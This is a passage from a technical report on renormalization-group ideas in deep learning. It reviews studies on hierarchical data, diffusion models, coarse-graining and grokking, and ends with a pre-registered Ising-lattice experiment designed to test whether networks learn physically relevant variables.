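Exchanging synonyms changes the string but not its class, so a network that has learned the rules should be insensitive to the exchange. The test replaces the lowest-level groups with random synonyms and divides the average squared change in a layer's activations by the average squared difference in activations between two unrelated strings. The ratio is near 0 if the exchange barely changes the activations, and near 1 if it changes them as much as switching to an unrelated string.

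The theory also predicts how many training examples a deep network needs:

P* ≈ n_c · m^L

With eight classes, eight symbols, eight synonyms, three levels and groups of two, P* is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. There are about 16.8 million possible strings.

P* = 4,096 is derived from the number of examples needed to recognise synonyms. Synonyms occur equally often as each other within any given class, so a network can group them by comparing their frequencies across classes. In 4,096 examples, a given pair of symbols appears at a given position about 64 times, or 8 times per class on average. Chance makes the count per class vary by about √8, or 2.8. The grammar also makes it vary by about 2.8, because it causes a relative variance of v/m^(L−1) = 1/8. With fewer examples, the variation from chance is larger than the variation from the grammar. A fourth level would raise P* to 32,768, while the number of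 possible strings would grow to 2.8 × 10^14.

When Cagnetta and colleagues varied m and L, deep convolutional networks needed about the predicted number of training examples. The networks' sensitivity to synonyms fell at the same training-set size as their test error. Networks with one hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible strings. The scaling with m^L is a demanding test because the number of examples a network needed could have scaled quite differently.

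However, the result depends on correlations between small groups and the class. If the rules made every low-level group occur equally often with every class, as in a parity problem, the higher-level symbols would be just as relevant to the label, but the frequencies would no longer show which groups are synonyms. The theory therefore predicts when a relevant variable can be learned. Architecture also matters, since a convolutional network whose filters line up with the groups doesn't have to learn where each group begins.

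Photographs don't come with a list of features that can be swapped without changing their meaning. *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (Petrini, Favero et al., 2021) therefore used small smooth deformations, which rarely change what an image shows. The paper compared a network's response to a deformation with its response to random noise of the same size. Across architectures, networks that responded less to deformations relative to noise tended to have a lower test error. This supports the idea that good classifiers discard such details, but the test covers only one kind of detail, chosen by the researchers, and doesn't identify the variables that remain.

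### Noise as a scale

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, offer another way to move from the grammar to photographs. Greenspan and colleagues consider them one of the clearest examples of RG-like behaviour and suggest that the relevant features are those that remain predictive across many noise levels. They say the parallel is incomplete, however, because diffusion is a trained, approximately invertible process on samples.

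Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2025), in *A phase transition in diffusion models reveals the hierarchical nature of data*, studied which features of an example survive when noise is added and the model then removes it. For the random hierarchy model, they could calculate the answer exactly, level by level, in a way that resembles an RG flow. If the noise is below a threshold, each symbol is easier to recover than those at lower levels of the hierarchy, and the class almost certainly survives. Above the threshold, errors accumulate from level to level and the class is lost.

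A threshold requires redundancy. If every possible group of symbols represents a higher-level symbol, one wrong symbol usually produces another one level up, because the altered group is a synonym of the original only by chance. If only a few groups are allowed, the error can be detected and corrected using the other symbols in the group.

The theory predicts that the chance of recovering the class drops suddenly at some noise level, while recovery of low-level features declines smoothly. Just past that level, the model should therefore produce an example of a different class that still contains pieces of the original. In the common picture, by contrast, noise destroys details first and the overall content last.

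Sclocchi and colleagues tested this prediction on photographs, using diffusion models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. To measure how much of the original image survived noising and denoising, they compared an image classifier's activations before and after. Similarity in the early layers fell smoothly as noise increased, while similarity in the late layers dropped much more sharply, as predicted.

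The sharp drop is the weaker part of the evidence, because it doesn't require a hierarchy. Data with two well-separated clusters and no levels also have a noise level at which the model stops reliably recovering the original cluster. The survival of low-level pieces in an image of a new class is more specific to a hierarchy. But the test assumes that a classifier's layers correspond to the levels of the data, which is part of what the theory is supposed to explain. Repeating the comparison with an untrained classifier would show how much of the result comes from the classifier's architecture rather than its training.

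*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, needs no such assumption about layers. It predicts that parts of an example change together in chunks, which are largest near the threshold. Diffusion models of both text and images showed this. The chunk size, which resembles a correlation length, could have stayed small at every noise level, which would have contradicted the prediction.

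### Simple statistics first

Researchers can also alter real data and measure when in training the change starts to affect a network's performance. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) replaced small photographs with random images that kept only the mean and covariance of each class. Early in training, networks trained on the random images classified real photographs about as well as networks trained on real photographs. Later, the networks trained on real photographs classified them more accurately, which suggests they had started to use more complex statistics.

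In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones with matching low-order statistics. Accuracy on the artificial images rose early in training and then fell. When they edited images so that the mean and covariance matched those of another class, networks early in training assigned the images to that class. Language models also did well early in training, and worse later, at predicting text generated from the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs.

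This is good evidence about the order of learning, but complexity here means the number of variables a statistic combines, whereas relevance in RG depends on how well an operator's influence survives over distance. The two orderings happen to agree in the Ising model, because the magnetization sums single spins and the energy sums products of pairs.

One test could distinguish whether a network learns the most relevant variables first or the simplest statistics first. It would replace each Ising spin with three spins, two of them random and the third chosen so that the product of all three equals the original. Single spins and pairs would then look completely random, but the product would carry the same long-range information. A network that learns simple statistics first should make no progress at the start, even though the most relevant variable is as relevant as before.

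### Coarse-graining the data

If discarding irrelevant variables helps a learner, training would probably favour them less. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Data coarse graining can improve model performance*, worked out when removing features before training helps linear regression with P input features and N training examples. Each feature's relevance is known by construction, because its coefficient determines how much it contributes to the target.

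Let q be the fraction of features that remain and η the fraction of the signal that remains, and write γ for P/N. Without a penalty on large weights, and with more examples than remaining features, the error in units of the noise variance is

R = [(1 − η) · SNR + qγ] / (1 − qγ)

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise. Removing a feature costs signal, which raises the first term. It also leaves fewer coefficients to estimate from noisy data, which lowers qγ.

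One of the simulated settings has 900 features, 1,200 examples and a signal-to-noise ratio of 4, with coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1. The formula gives an error of 3 with all the features. Removing the weakest 38 per cent lowers the error to about 1.3, even though it discards about 12 per cent of the information about the target. Removing the strongest 10 per cent raises the error to 5.4.

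Part of this gain only makes up for the lack of a penalty on large weights. With the best such penalty, removing the weakest 28 per cent of features still reduces the error from 1.15 to 0.90. This smaller benefit exists because the penalty treats all features alike. A learning method that already accounted for which features were weak would gain nothing from removing them.

Nguyen and colleagues removed the variables themselves and did not train any neural networks, so their study can't show that networks discard the same variables. It also defines relevance as usefulness for predicting the label and involves no distance or scale. It does show that the choice of variables matters, since removing features at random never lowers the error once the penalty is tuned.

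### Removing weak principal components

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) applies coarse-graining to the function a network computes. For a very wide network with random weights, one can calculate how strongly its outputs for any two inputs vary together. The principal components of these outputs are patterns across the data, and component k has variance λ_k. In many data sets, λ_k falls roughly as k^(−(1+α)). The theory assumes the target's squared strength in component k falls as k^(−(1+β)).

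After training on P examples, the network reproduces a fraction

λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

of each component of the target, where κ is the level of noise added during training. Components with high variance are learned almost completely, and weak ones hardly at all. The halfway point is at k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)). For α = 0.2, κ = 3.98 and 1,000 examples, it lies at component 100, and doubling the data moves it to about 178.

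The RG step averages over the weakest components and renumbers the others so they fill the original range. In an infinitely wide network trained on squared error, the components are independent, so removing some does not affect the rest. A finite width, or an extra fourth-power term in the loss, couples them with strength U. Removing weak components then changes the effective noise level and coupling of the rest.

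U has a range of scaling dimensions, rather than the single one it would have in physics, because the interaction has no proper notion of locality. In the simplest case, where β = 1 + α, the range runs from 2β − 1 to 2β. With α = 0.2, the range is 1.4 to 2.4, so the coupling always grows, which makes it relevant.

Coarse-graining stops at k_P, though, where the learned components begin. More data moves that point towards the weak components, which leaves fewer steps in which U can grow. With enough data, networks with different values of U should therefore have the same learning curve, but the amount needed can be very large. In the main numerical example (α = 0.2, β = 0.3), the leading part of the loss falls as P^(−1/6) and its slowest correction as P^(−1/3), so halving the correction relative to the leading part takes 64 times as much data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues likewise warn that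 the corrections may be significant at any realistic amount of data.

One test of the theory used a linear network with the fourth-power term, trained on artificial data. For each component, the theory predicted the simulated error more accurately than a theory that ignored U or treated it as a small first-order correction. Another test used the flow equations to choose new values of κ and U for a network trained on 500 examples. After suitable scaling, its errors matched those of a network trained on 1,000.

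The calculation passed these tests, but they do not yet test deep networks. The scaling-law graph compares one calculation with another. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only to check that its variances follow a power law and that its components overlap as the theory assumes. They left the comparison with real networks for later work.

The method leaves few choices about what to discard, since the variances fix the order. It relies on approximations, such as neglecting six-way couplings and assuming strong regularization, under which training and test error are predicted to be equal. It also predicts the exponents of the learning curve from α and β, which one can measure before training, so the prediction could fail. The leading exponents already follow from the older theory without U, so only the corrections would test the RG part. Even if the corrections matched,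 they wouldn't show that relevance matters more than variance, because this theory ranks variables by their variance.

### Grouping 500 neurons into 250 blocks

In their study of grokking, Chen and colleagues applied coarse-graining to the neurons of trained networks. The exponents in that study agreed with direct measurements to within 10 per cent. Each network had 500 hidden neurons and learned to add two numbers modulo 97. All 30 networks in the main set reached 99 per cent test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

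The "spin" of a neuron is the sum of its squared weights. The coupling between two neurons measures how much the effect of one spin on the loss depends on the other spin, and it is large when the neurons' activations and output weights both overlap. The researchers ordered the neurons with an eigenvector computed from these couplings. In this order, the closest 2.5 per cent of pairs were on average only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant 2.5 per cent. In a random order, there was no difference.

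Merging neighbours produces 250 blocks. The rule for doing so involves at least seven choices:

| Choice | What Chen and colleagues used | A possible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Spin of a neuron | Sum of its squared weights | Variance of its activation |
| Positions | A line | A plane, from two eigenvectors |
| Sign of the couplings | Ignored when ordering and averaging | Kept |
| Spin of a block | Mean of the two neurons | Their sum |
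| Couplings kept | Averages for nearest and next-nearest neighbours | More distant neighbours as well |
| Centre of the transition | Epoch 145, where accuracy rises fastest | Epoch 118, where the weights vary most between runs |
| Points that count in the fit | Almost only those next to the centre | A wider range |

Whether the directions are relevant depends on how a block's spin is defined. With the mean, the two eigenvalues of the RG map are 1.57 and −1.62, so both directions are relevant. If a block's spin were the sum instead, every block coupling would be a quarter as large, the eigenvalues would be 0.39 and −0.40, and both directions would be irrelevant. Monte Carlo RG on an Ising lattice doesn't allow this choice, because the coarse spins are again +1 or −1.

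The fit also relies mostly on a few of its 65 pairs of couplings. Pairs further from the centre count for less, and the five nearest carry 97 per cent of the total weight. By a standard measure, the 65 weighted pairs are equivalent to about 2.3 equally weighted ones. The map has three unknown numbers for each of its two outputs, so determining them would take at least three pairs without the small penalty added for stability.

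All five exponents follow from the two eigenvalues, which are almost equal in size, so they are not five separate successes. Giving both eigenvalues the same size, 1.59, and using nothing else reproduces all five direct measurements to within 12 per cent. The direct measurements also depend on choices. The exponent for the variance of the weights comes from epochs 153 to 171 and assumes a peak at epoch 145, although the variance peaks at epoch 118. Each of the three fits over training time covers only about a threefold range of distance from the assumed transition.

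The best evidence comes from networks that learned modular addition with seven different moduli. The epoch at which a network reaches 50 per cent accuracy varies from run to run, and the theory predicts that the relative spread shrinks as p^(−1/ν), where p is the modulus. The measured ν was 1.400, compared with 1.444 from the blocks. This measurement doesn't use the ordering or the blocks. It could easily have come out differently, since ν would be 2 if the timing were an average of p independent contributions and 1 if it were an average of p².

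The comparison assumes that the modulus acts as the system's length, even though the number of neurons stays at 500. Refitting the map with neurons merged at random would be a useful control. Chen and colleagues used a random order to check how couplings depend on distance, but not to recompute the exponents. If random blocks gave a similar ν, the agreement would not depend on the geometry they constructed.

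### What the scale-aware agenda would measure

The goal of Greenspan and colleagues' scale-aware interpretability agenda is a coarse-graining method that would be more practical than exponents. The method would take a set of features, a scale, a behaviour to preserve and an acceptable error. It would return a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on that behaviour, and a bound on the effect that all the discarded features can have. The behaviour could be next-token prediction or the output of a probe for something dangerous.

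The basic test is to disturb the discarded features and check whether the bound holds. Greenspan and colleagues also want to know whether the ranking stays stable under small changes to the data, the initial weights or the architecture, and whether coarse-graining creates new long-range interactions between features. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, one can check whether the features recover it.

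Random disturbances would be a poor test of a worst-case bound. If 1,000 directions count as irrelevant and only one is dangerous, a random disturbance of length 1 typically has a component of about 0.03 along that direction. A convincing test would have to search for the most harmful disturbance.

A test could fail because the method used the wrong scale, set its cut-off at the wrong level of detail or ranked features by the wrong criterion. Greenspan and colleagues add another possible cause, known from physics as a "dangerously irrelevant" variable. Its coupling shrinks under coarse-graining and looks negligible, but setting it to zero still changes the large-scale behaviour.

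One proposal is to build a toy model of renormalization and a general tool that extracts features from real networks at an adjustable level of detail. In the toy model, networks would learn data with a known hierarchy, much as in the random hierarchy model. Sparse autoencoders already provide a rough version of such a tool. A small one may have a single feature for "scientist", which a larger one splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Nobody knows yet whether such splits follow levels that the network uses.

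Most of the recent progress that Greenspan and colleagues list is groundwork. It includes code for generating hierarchical data, a proposal for identifying features from how a network's outputs respond to changes in its weights, and the theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues. They also list a paper that suggests tokenization as a natural scale for language, and a then-unpublished study of autoencoders designed to learn hierarchical features. Greenspan and colleagues leave both the toy model and the general tool for future work, and report no bound of the kind they want for a large model.

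## What results would count against the theories

A single disturbance that broke a guarantee of that kind would refute it. Most claims about physics and neural networks are harder to refute, partly because a sentence such as "networks learn the relevant variables" can stand for several claims, and evidence against a strong one doesn't count against the weaker ones.

### Four claims of different strength

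| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Some network can represent the predicted variable | A proof that no network of the stated size can compute it |
| Networks trained to near-optimal loss usually represent it | A batch of well-trained networks that lack it more often than "usually" allows |
| All capable learners represent it | One capable learner that doesn't |
| The theory names the variable before anyone looks | Well-trained networks that agree on a different variable |

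The claim that capable networks usually represent a given variable can be tested only if "usually" and "capable" are defined. If "usually" means in 80 per cent of training runs, then 11 or fewer successes in 20 runs would count against the claim, because a true rate of 80 per cent would produce so few only about 1 per cent of the time. "Capable" has to be defined without mentioning the variable, or else every network that lacks the variable is incapable by definition. The weaker claim that some network can represent the variable rules out almost nothing, since a wide enough network can approximate almost any function.

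Networks could converge on the same variable without anyone having predicted which one. If very different networks all converged on a quantity that no physicist had predicted, this would support Wentworth's hypothesis and count against the predictions from RG.

The scaling hypothesis, which holds that AI systems become more able as developers use more computing power to train them, has a similar problem. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak version from a strong one. The weak version predicts that test error falls as a power law, which they consider falsifiable but uninteresting unless lower error brings new abilities. The strong version holds that new abilities appear unpredictably. They argue that nothing can falsify it because it doesn't name the abilities or say when they will appear. By the same argument, a claim that networks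 converge on "natural" variables can't be falsified if it doesn't list those variables.

### Critics of natural abstraction

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 essay, asks which failures to share concepts would refute Wentworth's hypothesis. A supporter could blame a failure on differences in senses, surroundings, limits on memory and computation, or goals. The essay illustrates a difference in goals with two otherwise identical agents and a grid of 6×6 pixels. One agent scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the rim white and the centre black. The first would probably form the concept "top half" and the second the concept "rim". If every such difference excuses a failure, the hypothesis reduces to the claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

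In the discussion below the essay, a defender rejected most of these excuses. The defender said that the hypothesis would be false if systems in the same environment failed to converge, even with different goals and constraints, provided that they needed general-purpose abilities and had acquired them. Under that condition, small networks trained on Ising lattices can hardly refute the hypothesis, because they are about as specialised as the pixel agents.

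The defender also predicted that narrow systems use a subset of a discrete set of abstractions, never a continuous range of blends. Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions*, divide the hypothesis into nine claims and point out that no theorem supports this one. It is also hard to test. Suppose a linear network has to estimate the energy and magnetization of a lattice from a single internal number, and the experimenter gradually shifts the weight in the loss from magnetization to energy. At a fixed temperature with no field, the two quantities are uncorrelated, and the best single number jumps from pure magnetization to pure energy when the weights cross. If the network has to estimate the absolute magnetization instead, which is correlated with the energy, the best number is a blend at every weight. Both results follow from the statistics of the targets, so neither is much evidence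 for or against natural abstractions unless it departs from what optimal compression would give.

Erik and colleagues also complain that the theory is too informal. This makes it harder to refute, because a critic has to rule out every version of it instead of finding one counterexample to a precise claim. In 2023, Erik and colleagues found it worrying that no major experiment had tested the hypothesis, almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to do so.

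### Outcomes that would be hard to explain away

Five results would do serious damage, each under certain conditions:

- Networks reach the lowest possible loss, but a probe reads the predicted statistic no better than it does from untrained copies. The comparison proves nothing where untrained networks already score near the maximum, as they can for both relevant operators of the Ising model.
- A probe reads the statistic, but removing it leaves the output unchanged. This would refute a claim about how the network computes its answer. It wouldn't affect the natural latent theorem, which concerns only the information that the activations contain.
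- The exponent of a learned variable stays wrong as the lattice grows. Errors caused by the lattice's shape fade with scale, but the wrong magnetic exponent that decimation produces persists however wide the lattice is.
- Variance predicts the order of learning better than relevance does, on data that make the two disagree.
- Networks with different architectures reach equal loss, but no invertible map connects their features. Nobody can try every map, so a practical test has to limit itself to maps that a regression can find. Erik and colleagues supply a reason to accept this limit. A cryptographic scrambling function is invertible and preserves all the information in its input, yet undoing it is computationally hopeless. Two networks related only by such a function wouldn't share a concept in any useful sense.

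### When a defence is legitimate

Supporters of a theory can answer any of these results by pointing to a flaw in the experiment, and sometimes they will be right. A reasonable rule is to accept a defence if someone stated it before the result was known and it leads to a new prediction.

A network trained to label temperatures does not need the magnetization, and the factorization theorem shows this before any training. If the network fails to represent the magnetization, a supporter of the theory can therefore fairly blame the training task. This defence implies that the same network will represent the magnetization if it has to predict distant spins. If it does not, and the supporter blames the new task too, they are defining "the right task" as whichever task produces the variable.

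A supporter can fairly blame a failed prediction on a small lattice if the theory specifies how large the lattice must be. Erik and colleagues object that theorems about natural abstractions often hold only at infinite distance, while useful abstractions apply at finite distances. For example, the rotation speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. A supporter who relies on the infinite limit can dismiss every experiment as too small. In the XY model, no practical lattice is wide enough to remove the magnetization shortcut, so a supporter should propose changing the data rather than enlarging the lattice.

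A failed prediction can't be blamed on too little training once the network has reached the lowest possible loss, which researchers can calculate for Mess3 or the grid walks. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for photographs and text, and grokking shows that longer training can matter, so the experimenter has to fix the number of training steps beforehand.

A change of parametrization has the best theoretical support, because the theories define their variables only up to an invertible function. It also has a precedent in physics, where Nelson and Fisher (1975), in *Soluble Renormalization Groups and Scaling Fields for Low-Dimensional Ising Systems*, constructed a continuous range of distinct renormalization groups that all agree on critical behaviour. But changing the variables that describe the system itself can change the prediction. Erik and colleagues give the example of two particles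 that are always on the same side of a line's midpoint. Their positions share information, but their centre of mass and separation need not share any.

Whether distant parts of a system share information can depend on the variables used to describe it. In an Ising chain with free ends and no field, distant spins share some information, but the bonds, which record whether each pair of neighbours agrees, are completely independent. The bonds still determine the whole chain apart from one overall flip. A supporter who chooses the variables after seeing the result could claim that the theory predicted either outcome. The experimenter should therefore fix the variables and the permitted maps first, and try the same maps on untrained networks.

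The most dangerous defence of a theory that fails a test is that the experiment used the wrong notion of scale. This defence is always available for a network because, unlike a lattice, a network has no given distance. Greenspan and colleagues don't expect a single correct scheme, and they expect different scales typically to produce different flows. Trying many scales makes a false match likely. If each wrong scale has an independent 5 per cent chance of appearing to work, trying ten gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one false match. The study that merged neurons in grokking networks involved at least seven choices. Two options for each would give 128 versions of the analysis, about six of which would match by luck at the same rate. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the scale on one set of networks and testing its predictions on another.

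### A toolbox or a theory

Some researchers would say that all this misunderstands renormalization. Lauren Greenspan's 2025 roadmap for PIBBSS describes it as a collection of theoretical premises that support many practical techniques, not one prescriptive idea. Physicists treat RG much like calculus, which nobody tries to refute. When decimation gives the wrong magnetic exponent, they change the blocking rule and keep the framework. Greenspan and colleagues therefore don't claim that networks are strictly renormalizable. They use the framework to suggest questions and failure modes, and such a tool is worth keeping as long as it produces useful results, though individual results obtained with it can still be wrong.

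The opposing view is that the renormalization group is too flexible a tool to explain anything about abstraction in particular. *Renormalization group theory in physics and general science* (Yang, 2024) lists applications in epidemiology, economics, psychology and sociology. If researchers can coarse-grain an epidemic as readily as a neural network, then being able to coarse-grain a network reveals little about how it forms concepts.

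Philosophers have had a related argument about physics itself. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, argues that real-space RG, which groups spins into blocks, doesn't explain universality, because it derives exponents for one representative model and assumes that the other members of the universality class behave alike. Franklin illustrates the weakness with a traveller who finds that in every house the youngest child sleeps with their head lower than their feet. Each family gives a different reason, and even if all the reasons are true, they don't explain why the custom is shared. Franklin thinks field-theoretic RG does explain universality, because it identifies what the systems have in common and gives grounds for treating their differences as irrelevant.

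*Idealizations and analogies* (2021) describes a dispute about explanation in which Robert Batterman emphasises the deliberate elimination of details, while Marc Lange and Alexander Reutlinger emphasise the features that a model shares with real systems. According to *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026), the renormalization group (RG) explains why water and certain magnets behave alike by finding what stays the same under repeated coarse-graining.

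Franklin's standard is useful for neural networks. If a dense network and a transformer both learn the magnetization, each result is like a reason that covers only one family. Explaining why the architectures agree would require showing that their differences are irrelevant in the renormalization-group sense, meaning that the effects of those differences shrink under some flow, and the lattice experiments don't show this.

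Experiments on trained networks can refute an assumption that connects the renormalization group (RG) to training, such as the assumption that a network with a narrow layer keeps the most relevant operators of critical data. Refuting it would leave the physics intact, because RG as a whole is a toolbox of methods rather than a single testable claim. But anyone who uses this reason to dismiss a failed match as evidence against RG as an account of abstraction must also dismiss a successful match as evidence for it.

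### An experiment to register in advance

The following design is original to this report. It is meant to rule out as many of the defences as possible.

This test extends the earlier comparison of architectures, in which each network compresses a block into one number, z, to predict a distant region. The data are critical Ising lattices 32, 64 and 128 spins wide, with opposite edges joined. The input is an 8×8 block, and the target is every spin in another 8×8 block, centred half a lattice width away both horizontally and vertically. The task rewards long-range prediction, so it can't be the reason for a failure.

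Because only neighbouring spins interact, the block's 36 interior spins give no further information about the outside once the 28 edge spins are known. The predicted statistic therefore depends only on the edge spins. One can compute it without a network by holding those spins fixed, simulating the rest of the lattice and averaging the distant spins. These averages also give the lowest possible loss.

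To separate the theory from its rivals, the experimenter multiplies the four central spins by ten before the network receives them. This adds variance but no information. For the main measurement, the experimenter then replaces a block's interior with that of a block from an unrelated lattice. The interior score is the average squared change in z, divided by the average squared difference in z between two unrelated blocks. The score is 0 for a network that uses only the edge, about a third for one that computes the plain average of all 64 spins, and close to 1 for one that follows the direction of largest variance, which the four central spins dominate. A network with random weights scores about 0.94, so an untrained network can't pass by accident.

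A second task asks the network to reconstruct the signs of the 64 spins it received, again from one number. The accounts predict these interior scores:

| What decides the learned variable | Distant block, halfway through learning | Distant block, end | Reconstruction, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, for every learner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only what the task rewards (task shortcut) | No prediction | 0 | About 1/3 |
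| Simplicity (the plain average) | About 1/3 | About 1/3 | About 1/3 |
| Variance | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |

A network is "halfway" when it has achieved half of the possible reduction in loss. The experiment uses 360 small networks, with 20 runs for each combination of architecture, task and lattice width. The architectures are dense networks, convolutional networks without pooling, and transformers, each with about 100,000 weights.

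A run on the distant-block task qualifies if it achieves 95 per cent of the possible reduction in loss within 100,000 updates. The experimenter replaces runs that don't qualify, up to 40 attempts per group, and reports how many there were. The threshold is below 100 per cent because predictions at the exact optimum mathematically have to ignore the interior. The plain average is so closely correlated with the edge that predictions based on it probably come near the optimum too, so a low loss doesn't determine the result in advance.

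The registered thresholds, all for lattices 128 spins wide unless stated otherwise, are:

| Claim | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|
| Well-trained networks usually learn the predicted statistic | In every architecture, 11 or fewer of 20 runs on the distant block have an interior score below 0.1 |
| All capable learners do so when the task rewards it | This happens in any one architecture |
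| All capable learners do so whatever the task | Interior scores above 0.25 in most reconstruction runs |
| Relevance decides the order of learning | Median interior score above 0.6 halfway through the distant-block task |
| Different architectures converge | Median rank correlation of z below 0.8 between architectures but above 0.9 within each |
| The learned variable scales as RG predicts | The exponent test below fails, and larger lattices bring no improvement |
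| The network uses the statistic | Deleting it costs less than half of the reduction in loss |

The convergence test compares values of z on blocks with replaced interiors, ignoring their overall sign. On these blocks, the edge average and the plain average correlate at only about 0.6, so the test can distinguish between them. Using a rank correlation also allows for any increasing or decreasing re-encoding of z.

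The exponent test applies one trained network to pairs of blocks half a lattice apart, subtracts the mean of z from each block's value, and averages the product of the two results. Each time the lattice's width doubles, this average should fall to 84 per cent of its previous value if z behaves like the magnetic operator, and to 25 per cent if it behaves like the energy. The registered range is 81 to 87 per cent, which 100,000 lattices per width should be enough to resolve.

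The deletion test needs extra networks without the single-number bottleneck, because deleting that number, z, would remove everything. The experimenter deletes the direction in the last hidden layer that best predicts the statistic, then deletes random directions of equal variance for comparison.

Besides the usual probe controls, two more data sets check the procedure. One uses lattices at T = 4, where the correlation length is only 1.1 spins. The other pairs each block with a distant block from a different lattice. No network should do better than guessing on either data set, and if any does, the data contain a leak.

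The tests bear on different theories. The interior score tests a prediction that follows from conditional independence and would hold at any temperature. Only the exponent test depends on RG, and most variables that change sign when every spin flips would probably pass it. An interior score near 0 for the distant block and near a third for reconstruction would refute the claim that all learners keep the relevant variable whatever their task, but not the claim that they keep it when the task rewards it.
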